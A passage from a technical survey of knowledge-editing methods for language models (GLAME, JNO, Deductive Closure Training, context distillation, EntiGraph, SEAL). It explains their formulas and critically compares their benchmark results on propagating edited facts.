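Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing*, use the same formula in GLAME but find m<sub>*</sub> differently. ROME adjusts a free vector until the model gives the new answer, whereas GLAME computes the vector from the facts around the new object.

For the Burnham edit, GLAME would start with the path from the United Kingdom to Burnham and add a sample of Burnham's neighbours in Wikidata, such as his wife and his birthplace. It samples up to 20 neighbours for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and up to 40 for GPT-J. It prioritises less common relations because they tend to be more informative. GLAME runs the name of each entity and relation through the language model separately and takes a vector for each from one of the model's early layers.

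A relational graph neural network then combines these vectors. In each layer l, it updates the vector z of an entity s using its neighbours o and the relations r that connect them:

$$z_s^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{o \in N_s} W_1(z_o^l + z_r) + W_2 z_s^l\Big)$$

N<sub>s</sub> is the set of neighbours of s, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After one layer, Burnham's vector contains information about his wife. After two layers, some of that information has reached the United Kingdom's vector. GLAME adds this second-layer vector to the block's original output for the United Kingdom to get m<sub>*</sub>, then uses ROME's formula to compute the new weights.

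GLAME trains the matrices W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> for each edit, using this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(o^* \mid x_j, p) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here p is the prompt for the edited fact and each x<sub>j</sub> is a random piece of text placed before it. The first term rewards the model for naming Burnham as prime minister. The KL term, with weight λ, discourages changes in how the model completes "United Kingdom is a". The network receives the marriage as input, but neither term rewards the edited model for using it to name van Heel as the prime minister's spouse.

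This is a serious weakness. For GPT-J, W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> together contain about 34 million numbers in each layer, all used to produce one vector of length 4,096. Training can easily produce a vector that makes the model output "Andy Burnham" without using the neighbours' meanings. One would therefore expect GLAME's gain to be small.

### GLAME's results

Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured propagation with the portability score on CounterFactPlus, a set of 1,031 edits that insert false facts, with multi-hop questions. For example, after an edit changes Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, the model should answer "cheesesteaks" when asked for a famous food from the city he comes from.

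They also tested ROME-KG and MEMIT-KG, which use ROME and MEMIT to write the graph facts into the model as extra edits. In the table, edit success is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the old one.

| Method | GPT-2 XL edit success | GPT-2 XL portability | GPT-J edit success | GPT-J portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.20% | 10.18% | 16.30% | 11.44% |
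| ROME | 99.95% | 21.43% | 100.00% | 29.67% |
| ROME-KG | 73.85% | 5.24% | 68.90% | 13.68% |
| MEMIT | 93.79% | 18.71% | 100.00% | 29.77% |
| MEMIT-KG | 53.09% | 9.99% | 53.75% | 8.63% |
| GLAME | 99.84% | 23.95% | 100.00% | 33.04% |

GLAME scores 2.5 points (12%) higher than the next-best editor on GPT-2 XL and 3.3 points (11%) higher on GPT-J. The researchers removed the answers to the test questions from the graph samples, so these gains can't come from GLAME receiving the answers as input. But each score has a sampling error of nearly 3 points either way, about as large as the gains. Comparing the methods question by question would be more precise, since they all answered the same questions.

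The graph structure seems to help a little. Replacing GLAME's graph network with an ordinary one that ignores how the entities are connected lowered portability to 21.73% on GPT-2 XL and 30.45% on GPT-J, close to ROME's scores. Another useful test would be to give GLAME the neighbours of an unrelated entity. If portability stayed the same, the content of the neighbouring facts would not matter.

On MQuAKE, GPT-J scored 35.1% when edited with GLAME and 33.2% with ROME. These scores can't be compared with K-Edit's 14.5%, because GLAME's test only checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, while K-Edit's test requires the model to produce the answer.

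### Why extra edits failed in one study and helped in another

ROME-KG and MEMIT-KG scored 9 to 21 points lower on portability than plain ROME and MEMIT. K-Edit also uses MEMIT to write graph facts into GPT-J, but it improved multi-hop accuracy. The wording of the extra edits most likely explains the difference.

In one example, ROME-KG and MEMIT-KG write in "Spike Hughes originates from Washington, capital of United States of America". If the subject is Spike Hughes, as the sentence suggests, every extra edit has nearly the same key as the original edit. A matrix can produce only one value for each key. Suppose MEMIT has to give one key k several different values, m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>n</sub>. The least-squares solution for that key is their average:

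$$\min_{\hat W} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\hat W k - m_i\|^2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \hat W k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

With 20 extra edits, the original edit would contribute only 1/21 of the result. ROME makes its edits one after another, so each new edit would overwrite the last. The edit success scores on GPT-J fit this explanation. They fall from 100% to 69% for ROME and 54% for MEMIT, so the model often loses the edited fact that the question starts from.

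K-Edit avoids most of this problem because "the United Kingdom Prime Minister" and "the United Kingdom" end in different tokens and so have different keys. Its extra edits about the prime minister still share a key with one another, but they don't interfere with the original edit. In a similar test with single edits, K-Edit's edit success stayed at 100%.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues suggest, more generally, that ROME-KG damages the model by changing its weights so many times, and that MEMIT-KG adds so much information that it interferes with the original edit. OneEdit's score declines when it uses too many triples, which supports the explanation for MEMIT-KG.

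The tests also differ in that K-Edit's extra edits could include the facts being tested, while the CounterFactPlus experiments excluded the answers. This difference accounts for about half of K-Edit's gain, but it can't explain why extra edits would do worse than none. Running K-Edit's prompts on CounterFactPlus would show how much the wording matters.

### Planning the edits together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, first tested five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and GLAME, by editing one fact at a time in GPT-J and checking related facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did. But 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. In one example, the edit moves LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers.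 After this edit with ROME or MEMIT, the model also gave the Lakers as the team that drafted him, although the Cavaliers drafted him.

Facts were more likely to be damaged when their keys were close to the edited fact's key or close together. A matrix treats similar keys similarly. If Ŵ turns k<sub>i</sub> into v<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> into v<sub>j</sub>, then v<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>j</sub> = Ŵ(k<sub>i</sub> − k<sub>j</sub>), so

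$$\|v_i - v_j\| \le \|\hat W\|\,\|k_i - k_j\|$$

If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values have to be 5 apart, Ŵ must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 50. A matrix that does this is likely to disturb other facts.

Their method, joint neighbourhood optimization (JNO), chooses the values for all the related facts together before it changes any weights. It starts with two lists. One contains facts that should change, which JNO finds with logical rules from Wikidata, following *ChainEdit* (2025). The other contains facts that should stay the same, such as a country's capital and currency when its president changes. JNO then chooses a value v<sub>i</sub> for each fact that should change, including the edited one, by minimizing

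$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first sum rewards the right answer for every fact on the list, whereas GLAME's loss rewards it only for the edited fact. The sum weighted by α keeps each new value close to the old one. This constraint is stronger when d<sub>i</sub> is large, which means the fact's key closely resembles the key of a fact to be preserved. The sum weighted by β pulls values together more strongly when their keys are close, because s<sub>ij</sub> is roughly one divided by the squared distance between the keys. For example, a squared distance of 0.25 gives a weight of 4, and a squared distance of 4 gives a weight of 0.25.

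Finally, JNO checks whether the planned values still produce the right answers. It cancels the whole edit if the edited fact or more than one related fact fails. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it cancelled 31 of 839 edits from RippleEdits.

Huang and colleagues compared JNO with simpler ways of using the same facts. Every version in this table changes the weights with a MEMIT-style update.

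| Method | Logical generalization | Two-hop questions | Relation specificity | Forgetfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact only | 58.5% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Related facts added as edits | 61.6% | 43.9% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| Values planned together | 69.7% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 60.3% |

Adding the related facts raises the two-hop score by 4.8 points, and planning the values together raises it by another 11.9. Planning them together also improves relation specificity by 22.7 points over only adding the facts, so how the editor combines the facts seems to matter more than having them.

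Much of the gain depends on cancelling bad edits. Without the check, JNO scored 49.3% on two-hop questions, only 5.4 points above simply adding the facts. The check cancelled fewer than 4% of the edits, but Huang and colleagues made the edits in sequence, so a bad edit can harm every edit that follows.

JNO's scores may also count many facts that JNO wrote in directly. The researchers didn't use the test questions or answers to build their lists, but the rules can produce the same facts that RippleEdits tests. The two-hop score also includes Compositionality II questions, which a model can answer by copying the edited object. Removing the tested facts from the lists, as Markowitz and colleagues did with K-Edit, would measure propagation better.

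Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee anything about facts outside it. Two edited matrices can give the same results for every listed fact and different results for another one. Making the lists longer didn't help much. Adding facts two steps away raised the scores on related facts by about half a point and increased the time per edit from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds.

These scores are comparable only within the study. *SUIT* (2025) reports 18.8% for MEMIT on logical generalization, using 100 single edits from the same part of RippleEdits, while Huang and colleagues report 55 to 58%, depending on the model. They gave MEMIT the related facts as extra edits, which probably explains some of the difference.

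### Gaps and errors in the graph

All of these methods depend on what the graph contains. If Wikidata had no entry for Burnham's wife, K-Edit couldn't write an extra edit about her. In the experiment without the tested facts, K-Edit kept about half of its gain, which gives a rough idea of the loss, but it still had other facts about the new object. If the graph contained nothing about Burnham, K-Edit would do the same as MEMIT, and GLAME would have no neighbours to add. Newly important people and companies are probably the most likely to have entries with few facts, and they are often the subject of new edits.

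Zhang, Xi and colleagues found that OneEdit performed worse when the graph lacked the facts needed to answer a question. RULE-KE can query a language model for a missing name, but a model trained before the change may give an outdated answer.

Wrong facts in a knowledge graph can be worse than missing ones. K-Edit treats the graph as correct, so its extra edits can contradict a benchmark's edits when the benchmark uses several false ones. Suppose one edit makes Bill Gates the owner of the Los Angeles Lakers and another moves his birthplace from Seattle to New York. The graph still lists Seattle, so K-Edit adds an edit giving Seattle as the birthplace of the Lakers' owner, which contradicts the second edit. This may be one reason K-Edit scored 22.4% on MQuAKE questions with one edit but 13.9% on those with two. Edits that reflect real changes would cause fewer conflicts, provided someone updates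 the graph before editing the model.

JNO tolerates some errors in its related facts. When Huang and colleagues replaced a random 10% of these facts with facts from other edits, the two-hop score fell from 58.2% to 56.7%. With 30% replaced, it fell to 51.6%. They also had a language model check 200 of the original lists of related facts for RippleEdits, and it judged 92.5% to be free of errors and contradictions.

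Even with a complete graph, K-Edit can leave a model unable to answer some related questions. If the model has never learned whom Burnham married, K-Edit can edit it to name van Heel as the prime minister's spouse. But K-Edit doesn't edit the triple (Andy Burnham, spouse, Marie-France van Heel), because it assumes that the model already knows this fact. The model may therefore still be unable to answer "Who is Andy Burnham's wife?"

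## Are paraphrases enough, or must implications be written out?

K-Edit can add only the related facts that its knowledge graph contains. Another option is to fine-tune on text that a language model writes about the edit. The text can reword the new fact (paraphrases) or state its consequences (implication data). Paraphrases help the edited model answer more wordings of the same question but do little for entailed facts. Implication data helps much more with entailed facts, but much of the measured gain probably comes from questions whose answers the generated text already contains.

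### Fine-tuning on paraphrases

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, set out to show that ordinary fine-tuning can compete with editors such as MEMIT. They split each fact into a prompt π, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and an object o, "English". Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{(\pi, o)\,\in\, E \cup P \cup R} \log p_\theta(o \mid \pi)$$

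where E is the set of edits, P contains paraphrases of them, and R contains other facts that should stay the same. The loss covers only the object, so the model doesn't learn to produce the prompt itself.

Gangadhar and Stratos edited 10,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset into GPT-J at once, with 15 paraphrases and 20 other facts for each edit. To make each paraphrase, they put a few random words from the unedited model, such as "The present invention relates", in front of the original prompt without rewording it. The scores below show how often the model gave the right object a higher probability than the wrong one.

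| Training data | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Similar facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Edits and paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Edits, paraphrases and other facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

The paraphrases added 30 points on reworded prompts, and the other facts reversed most of the damage to similar facts. But the model's longer writing became much more repetitive. Its fluency score, which measures the variety of its word sequences, fell from 622 to 352. Adding some Wikipedia text to the training brought the score back to 609 and lowered overall editing performance by less than two points.

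None of these tests measures whether a model learns the consequences of an edit, and the training gives little reason to expect that it would. Every paraphrase ends in the new object, so a model can fit them all by copying that object. Shi's models, fine-tuned on real rewordings, still did badly on non-verbatim questions.

Fine-tuning has a poor reputation as an editing method partly because of how researchers ran it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier comparisons had the model learn each edit before starting the next. Cycling through all the edits in small batches, as in normal training, worked substantially better. This helps the model retain the edits, but the training text still doesn't include their implications.

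### Deductive Closure Training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have the model write out part of this closure and then train on it. One of their examples is the false fact "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". The method works as follows:

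1. The model reads this statement, called the seed, and lists statements that it implies, such as "The UK is famous for country music". It can also use facts it already knows. Because the steam train is a British invention, it can conclude that country music and the steam train come from the same country.
2. The model writes statements that contradict the seed. One might be "Country music originated in the United States".
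3. In an optional double-check, the model judges whether the seed really implies or contradicts each statement. The program drops those that fail.
4. The program labels each statement true or false, in a way that is consistent with the seed.
5. Fine-tuning uses the statements labelled true.

In step 4, the model estimates how likely each statement r<sub>j</sub> is to have the label t<sub>j</sub>. The program chooses the consistent set of labels with the highest product:

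$$\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. If the seed is false, any labels for the other statements are allowed. Suppose the model gives the seed a 0.1 probability of being true, the implication about the UK's fame 0.2, and the contradiction about the United States 0.95. The best choices with a true seed and with a false seed are:

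| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001 |
| False | False | True | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 |

Without a further constraint, the procedure would reject the edit. Rejecting seeds is useful when the model has written them itself and some may be wrong, a use that Akyürek and colleagues also tested. For an edit, they fix the seed as true, which leaves only the first row. The model then trains on the seed and its implication, and the program discards the contradiction.

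### Results on MQuAKE

For MQuAKE, Akyürek and colleagues compared two prompts for writing implications. In the simpler one, they ask for five implications of the edit. In the second, they first ask for five related facts and then for statements that combine those facts with the edit. They call these statements correlative implications. In the second prompt's worked example, the edit is that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. Combining it with the related fact that the capital of Russia is Moscow gives the implication that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow.

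The model turned each statement into a question and answer, and Akyürek and colleagues used these pairs to train a LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B. They scored it only on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. MeLLo, one of the baselines, stores the edits outside the model and retrieves them when needed.

| Method | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
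| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Implications | 20.0% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Correlative implications | 41.7% | 29.4% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds of implication | 30.0% | 35.6% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Correlative implications do best with ten edits, at 41.7%. The advantage shrinks as the number of edits grows, though training on both kinds of implication still beats every baseline at 1,000. The smaller tests are noisy. With ten edits, each run has only 30 questions and the implication methods have standard errors of 5 to 7 points, so it's unclear whether adding the simple implications to the correlative ones helps.

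These scores don't show how well the model works out consequences that weren't in its training text. The worked example in the correlative prompt covers the language, leader, continent, capital and currency of a person's new country. Many MQuAKE questions are about facts like these, so the model may have written and trained on many of the test answers. Akyürek and colleagues didn't score those questions separately. They also didn't test fine-tuning on several paraphrases per edit, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having more text about each edit.

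### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that give B and ask for A. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" may be unable to name Karen Lawrence's child. The reversed fact follows from the original without any other knowledge, so missing background facts can't explain the failure.

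Akyürek and colleagues tested their method on Berglund's benchmark using a general prompt that doesn't ask for reversals. They also checked a sample of the generated text by hand to see how often the model had written a reversal anyway.

| Order in training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on continuations | Deductive Closure Training | Facts whose reversal the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 2.2% | 7.1% | 48.3% | 22% |
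| Person, then description | 3.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 6% |
| Description, then person | 3.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 43% |

The three middle columns give accuracy on reversed questions. For parents and children, the model answered 48.3% correctly after writing reversals for about 22% of the facts. Even if every written reversal led to a right answer, the model must also have answered about a third of the remaining questions correctly. Practice on some parent–child reversals therefore seems to help with others. The estimate is rough because the 22% comes from a sample, and it covers only one relation.

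The last row shows the opposite pattern. The model wrote reversals for 43% of these facts but answered only 15.7% of the questions. Here its answer had to match a whole description exactly, such as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany". So even when the answer is in the training text, the model may not learn it well enough to repeat it.

### Matching the model with the fact in its prompt

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used generated text differently. They edit a model by context distillation, which Doc-to-LoRA later used to train its hypernetwork. The new information is a sentence d that defines an entity, such as ChatGPT. A language model writes five short continuations of the definition. The teacher keeps the original weights θ<sub>0</sub> and sees the definition before each continuation c, while the student θ sees only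 the continuation. The loss covers the tokens after the entity's name:

$$L = \frac{1}{n-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j})\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\big)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the continuation, and ℓ is the position where the entity's name ends. If the continuation begins "ChatGPT can", a teacher given the definition of ChatGPT as a chatbot assigns "respond" a higher probability, and the student learns to do the same. Where the definition doesn't affect the teacher's prediction, the two models' predictions already match, so the student has little to learn.

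The main test uses 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a phrase missing, about entities that first appeared in 2022. Only 29 of the missing phrases occur in the entity's definition, so copying from it can't help much. The score is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct phrase a higher probability. The recovered shares below are based on perplexity, not accuracy.

| Method | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Recovered share | Llama-2-7B | Recovered share |
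|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 0.27 | 9.0 | −0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on definition and continuations | 28.9 | 0.23 | 8.9 | −0.21 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 0.43 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 25.3 | 0.63 | 7.8 | 0.57 |
| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.00 |

Distillation recovers roughly half of the gain from the prompt, while fine-tuning on the definition makes the 7-billion-parameter model worse.

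The continuations don't need to be about the entity. Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced them with text about other entities, preceded by the right entity's name, and GPT-Neo's perplexity still fell by 4.3, compared with 5.7 for the proper continuations. With the proper continuations but the wrong definition, it rose by 2.6. Most of the useful information must therefore come from the teacher's predictions, which reflect the definition at every token, so distillation can pass on an implication that the training text never states.

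The method did less well on facts that contradict what the model knows. On 150 CounterFact edits to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on 79% of direct prompts, compared with 100% for ROME. The preservation score for neighbouring facts fell from 54% to 23%. On MQuAKE, Akyürek and colleagues found that it did worse than fine-tuning on the continuations, which scored below 5%.

### When a generated implication is wrong

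Fine-tuning on a false implication can add a false fact to the model. After the Burnham edit, for example, a model might write that the prime minister's wife is Victoria Starmer, because that was true under the previous prime minister. Training on this sentence would reinforce the answer the edit was supposed to change.

Errors like this are common in generated implications. Akyürek and colleagues judged 78% of the simple implications for MQuAKE plausible and 69% of the correlative ones. In one case, the edit associated the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a Finnish form of baseball. The model drew on pesäpallo's popularity in Finland and wrote that Billups was born there. Fixing the seed as true doesn't prevent this error, because the labelling step then treats every generated implication as true too. Only the double-check can remove the claim about his birthplace.

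In a sample of 100 implications and contradictions for a different dataset, the double-check removed about two thirds of the statements, many of them valid, and raised the valid share from about three quarters to 82%.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about well-known entities. When the model wrote its own seeds, Deductive Closure Training reached 83.5% accuracy with its consistency check and 77.5% without it, starting from the same number of generated statements. This test concerns improving existing knowledge, where false seeds can also do damage. For MQuAKE edits, the correlative implications were less often plausible but led to much higher scores, so the errors didn't cancel the benefit. But Akyürek and colleagues tested only multi-hop questions after those edits, so damage to other facts, such as Billups's real birthplace, wouldn't show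 up.

Distillation is probably less sensitive to false text than ordinary fine-tuning. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-Neo generated text saying that NewJeans, a K-pop group from 2022, had debuted in November 2007. Ordinary fine-tuning on that text would make the date more likely. Distillation only trains the student to match the probability the teacher gives the date, which may be low. The student will still copy any mistakes the teacher makes.

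### Paraphrases, implications and self-made questions

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared the three kinds of text directly. They invented 75 news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions per item. One item defines an operation called addiplication as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) × 4 = 28.

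Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote their own training text, which consisted of paraphrases of the news item, paragraphs about its implications, or questions that the models then answered with the item in the prompt. Park and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 1,024 short conversations per item for each kind of text. This comparison is fairer than the MQuAKE one because extra training examples can't explain the differences.

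Paraphrases were ineffective on the 14-billion-parameter model, while implications and self-made questions both brought large improvements. Self-made questions worked best across the model sizes. In mathematics and coding, the larger models came close to the accuracy they reach with the news in the prompt, but a clear gap remained in the other three areas.

The implications may have done worse because many were vague. In one item, a virus makes raw chicken safe to eat. A 3-billion-parameter model responded with paragraphs about public health, new jobs and possible effects on soil and water. Very little of this could answer a specific question. When the model writes its own question, it has to give a definite answer, and it also writes out its reasoning first.

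These results probably don't show how well the models handle consequences they haven't practised. A model that writes about a thousand questions on one short news item is likely to cover many of the obvious questions, including some close to the five in the test. Park and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before choosing an answer. A model that can recall the definition of addiplication can then work out the answer, 28, step by step, which is easier than answering a multi-hop question immediately.

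### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran similar tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most of their datasets use nonsense words so that the model can't rely on what it already knows. One dataset has 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Each comparison appears ten times with different opening words, much like Gangadhar and Stratos's paraphrases.

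The researchers compared fine-tuning on the original text, putting the training set in the prompt, and fine-tuning on text to which a language model had added its own inferences. The model generated these additions from two kinds of prompt. With a local prompt, it reworded a single sentence and drew inferences from it. With a global prompt, it saw the whole dataset and inferred what follows from one document when combined with the others.

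On Berglund's invented celebrities, the model scored near zero on reversed questions after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored almost perfectly with the dataset in its prompt, and about as well after fine-tuning on the added inferences. These inferences also helped with the nonsense comparisons, even though ordinary fine-tuning had already repeated each of those facts with ten different openings. Repeating a fact in new contexts is therefore a poor substitute for stating its reversal.

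The reversal results mainly measure how well a model learns answers that are already in its training text. The local prompt's worked example turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", so the generated text probably contains most of the reversals in the test. This helps explain why the scores are so much higher than the 48.3% from Deductive Closure Training, whose general prompt produced far fewer reversals. Lampinen and colleagues also used a different test, in which the model chose among given answers.

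A larger dataset tests longer inferences. Its 2,200 short documents describe 110 categories, with nonsense words in place of terms such as "dog" and "mammal". For example, a model might have to infer that dogs are warm-blooded from documents stating that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. Adding inferences to the training data improved fine-tuned models' performance on these questions, often beyond that of models given the documents in the prompt. But when the documents gave only a category's parent, its other properties remained very difficult to infer, and even putting the documents in the prompt helped only slightly.

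### Keeping the fact out of the examples

The arrangement of the generated text also matters. When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training conversation, followed by a question and answer about it, almost all of the learning disappeared at every model size. They call this effect contextual shadowing.

This is probably because the model can get the answer from the news item. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 when the item is present and 0.01 when it is absent. The loss is 0.05 with the item and 4.6 without it, so training with the item present changes the weights very little. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect when they split documents into separate sentences. Splitting consistently improved training on generated inferences, but without those inferences it sometimes made the results worse.

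Contextual shadowing may also explain some of the poor results from fine-tuning on continuations. Padmanabhan et al. and Akyürek et al. both kept the new fact in front of each continuation in this baseline, so its low MQuAKE scores are weak evidence against training on continuations.

### Questions whose answers nobody wrote

Shi's comparison from November 2026 comes closest to separating the two cases. It includes CaKE, whose practice questions come from an outside language model, and the method from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026). The latter presents each new fact in a background story. The model recalls related old facts, writes questions that combine them with the new one, and answers them with the story in its prompt. Context distillation then trains it to answer without the story. Shi's version used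 about five such questions per edit.

The table covers the 213 MQuAKE questions in which the new object is only an intermediate step. The last row gives the unedited models' accuracy on the original chains.

| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and six paraphrases | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| With CaKE's practice questions added | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| With self-made multi-hop questions added | 34% | 38% | 38% |
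| No edit (old answers) | 54% | 51% | 52% |

CaKE does no better than paraphrases here. On the standard two-hop test, where most answers are the new object itself, it gains 4 to 7 points. Shi attributes all of CaKE's gains to questions whose answers were already in its training text. Self-made questions add 4 to 8 points on the harder set. Each gain there is close to the sampling error of about 6 points, but all three models improved.

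Gao and colleagues report a substantial improvement on complex multi-hop questions with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B. Those models are four to ten times larger than the ones in Shi's table, and Shi required an answer within a few tokens, without written reasoning. CaKE's score rises to 42% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, only 4 points above the score for paraphrases.

As with meta-training, some of the gain from training on questions may come from practice at answering questions. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that fine-tuning on plain text gave only marginal gains on two multi-hop benchmarks, while fine-tuning on questions and answers gave the highest accuracy. A fair test of implication data would therefore match the amount of practice across training sets and score only questions whose answers never appeared in the generated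 text.

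## How much synthetic text is needed, and who should write it?

Most of the implication data described so far consists of a few statements or questions per edit. To teach a model whole passages, researchers generate far more, from about 25,000 tokens for a news article to 1.7 million for a long article or short book. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on enough text that it wrote itself can answer questions about a passage as well as if the passage were in its prompt. But these tests mostly measure recall. The best evidence that models use such text to reason about entailed facts comes from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 20 million tokens per fact.

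### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Training on the documents themselves made the model slightly worse at answering questions about them. One likely reason is that each fact appears in too few forms. Their method, EntiGraph, generates more varied text in two steps:

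1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The program picks pairs and triples of these entities, and the language model writes about how they are related in the document.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, 350 times the length of the originals. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on this text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting. They tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without providing the documents.

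Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. Rephrasing the documents helped less, and the researchers stopped generating rephrasings at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so its prior knowledge of them can't explain all of Llama's gain.

The original Llama model scored 60.4% with retrieved passages in its prompt, so EntiGraph's recovered share is 0.80. That baseline is fairly low, since GPT-4 scored 86.1% with access to the documents.

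### How relating entities may supply missing hops

Suppose an article says in one place that Andy Burnham is the British prime minister and in another that he is married to Marie-France van Heel. A model trained on the article may learn both facts without connecting the United Kingdom to van Heel. If EntiGraph picks those two entities, the language model writing the synthetic text has to write out the connection.

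Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this process. It treats a document as a graph of V entities, in which some ordered pairs have a direct link. Each step picks a random pair (x, y) and looks for a path between them. If there is one, the generated text links x directly to y and to every entity along the way. Suppose k of the V(V − 1) possible pairs would lead to text containing a particular link. The probability that the link has appeared after t steps is

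$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{V(V-1)}\right)^t$$

With 100 entities there are 9,900 ordered pairs. After 200 steps, a link with k = 50 has a 64% chance of having appeared, and a link with k = 1 has a 2% chance. The rarer link needs about 9,900 steps to reach 63%. This is why accuracy in the mathematical model rises quickly at first, then slows and levels off. A curve of this form closely fits the measured scores, but it is so flexible that the fit is probably consistent with many other explanations too.

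The mathematical model assumes that a language model memorizes the links in its training text and infers nothing beyond them. Under this assumption, EntiGraph supplies the missing links by stating them in the synthetic text, so the trained model never has to combine two facts itself.

EntiGraph also can't link two entities unless the document contains a path between them. If the article didn't mention Burnham's marriage, EntiGraph probably wouldn't pick van Heel as an entity. Propagating an edit usually requires this kind of link, between the new text and a fact the model has already learned.

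### SEAL

EntiGraph uses a fixed prompt and a stronger model as its writer. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead trained a model to write better training text for itself. Their method, SEAL, starts from the kind of implications used in Deductive Closure Training. One round works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions, and writes five different lists of implications.
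2. For each list, the program trains a new LoRA adapter and asks the adapted model the questions without the passage. It repeats this three times and averages the scores.
3. The program keeps the best list for each of 50 passages.
4. The model trains on those 50 lists, so that it writes more like them in future.

This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with accuracy on the questions as the reward. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds, then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. They trained on the passages either one at a time, starting from the original model, or all together.

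| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and untrained implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
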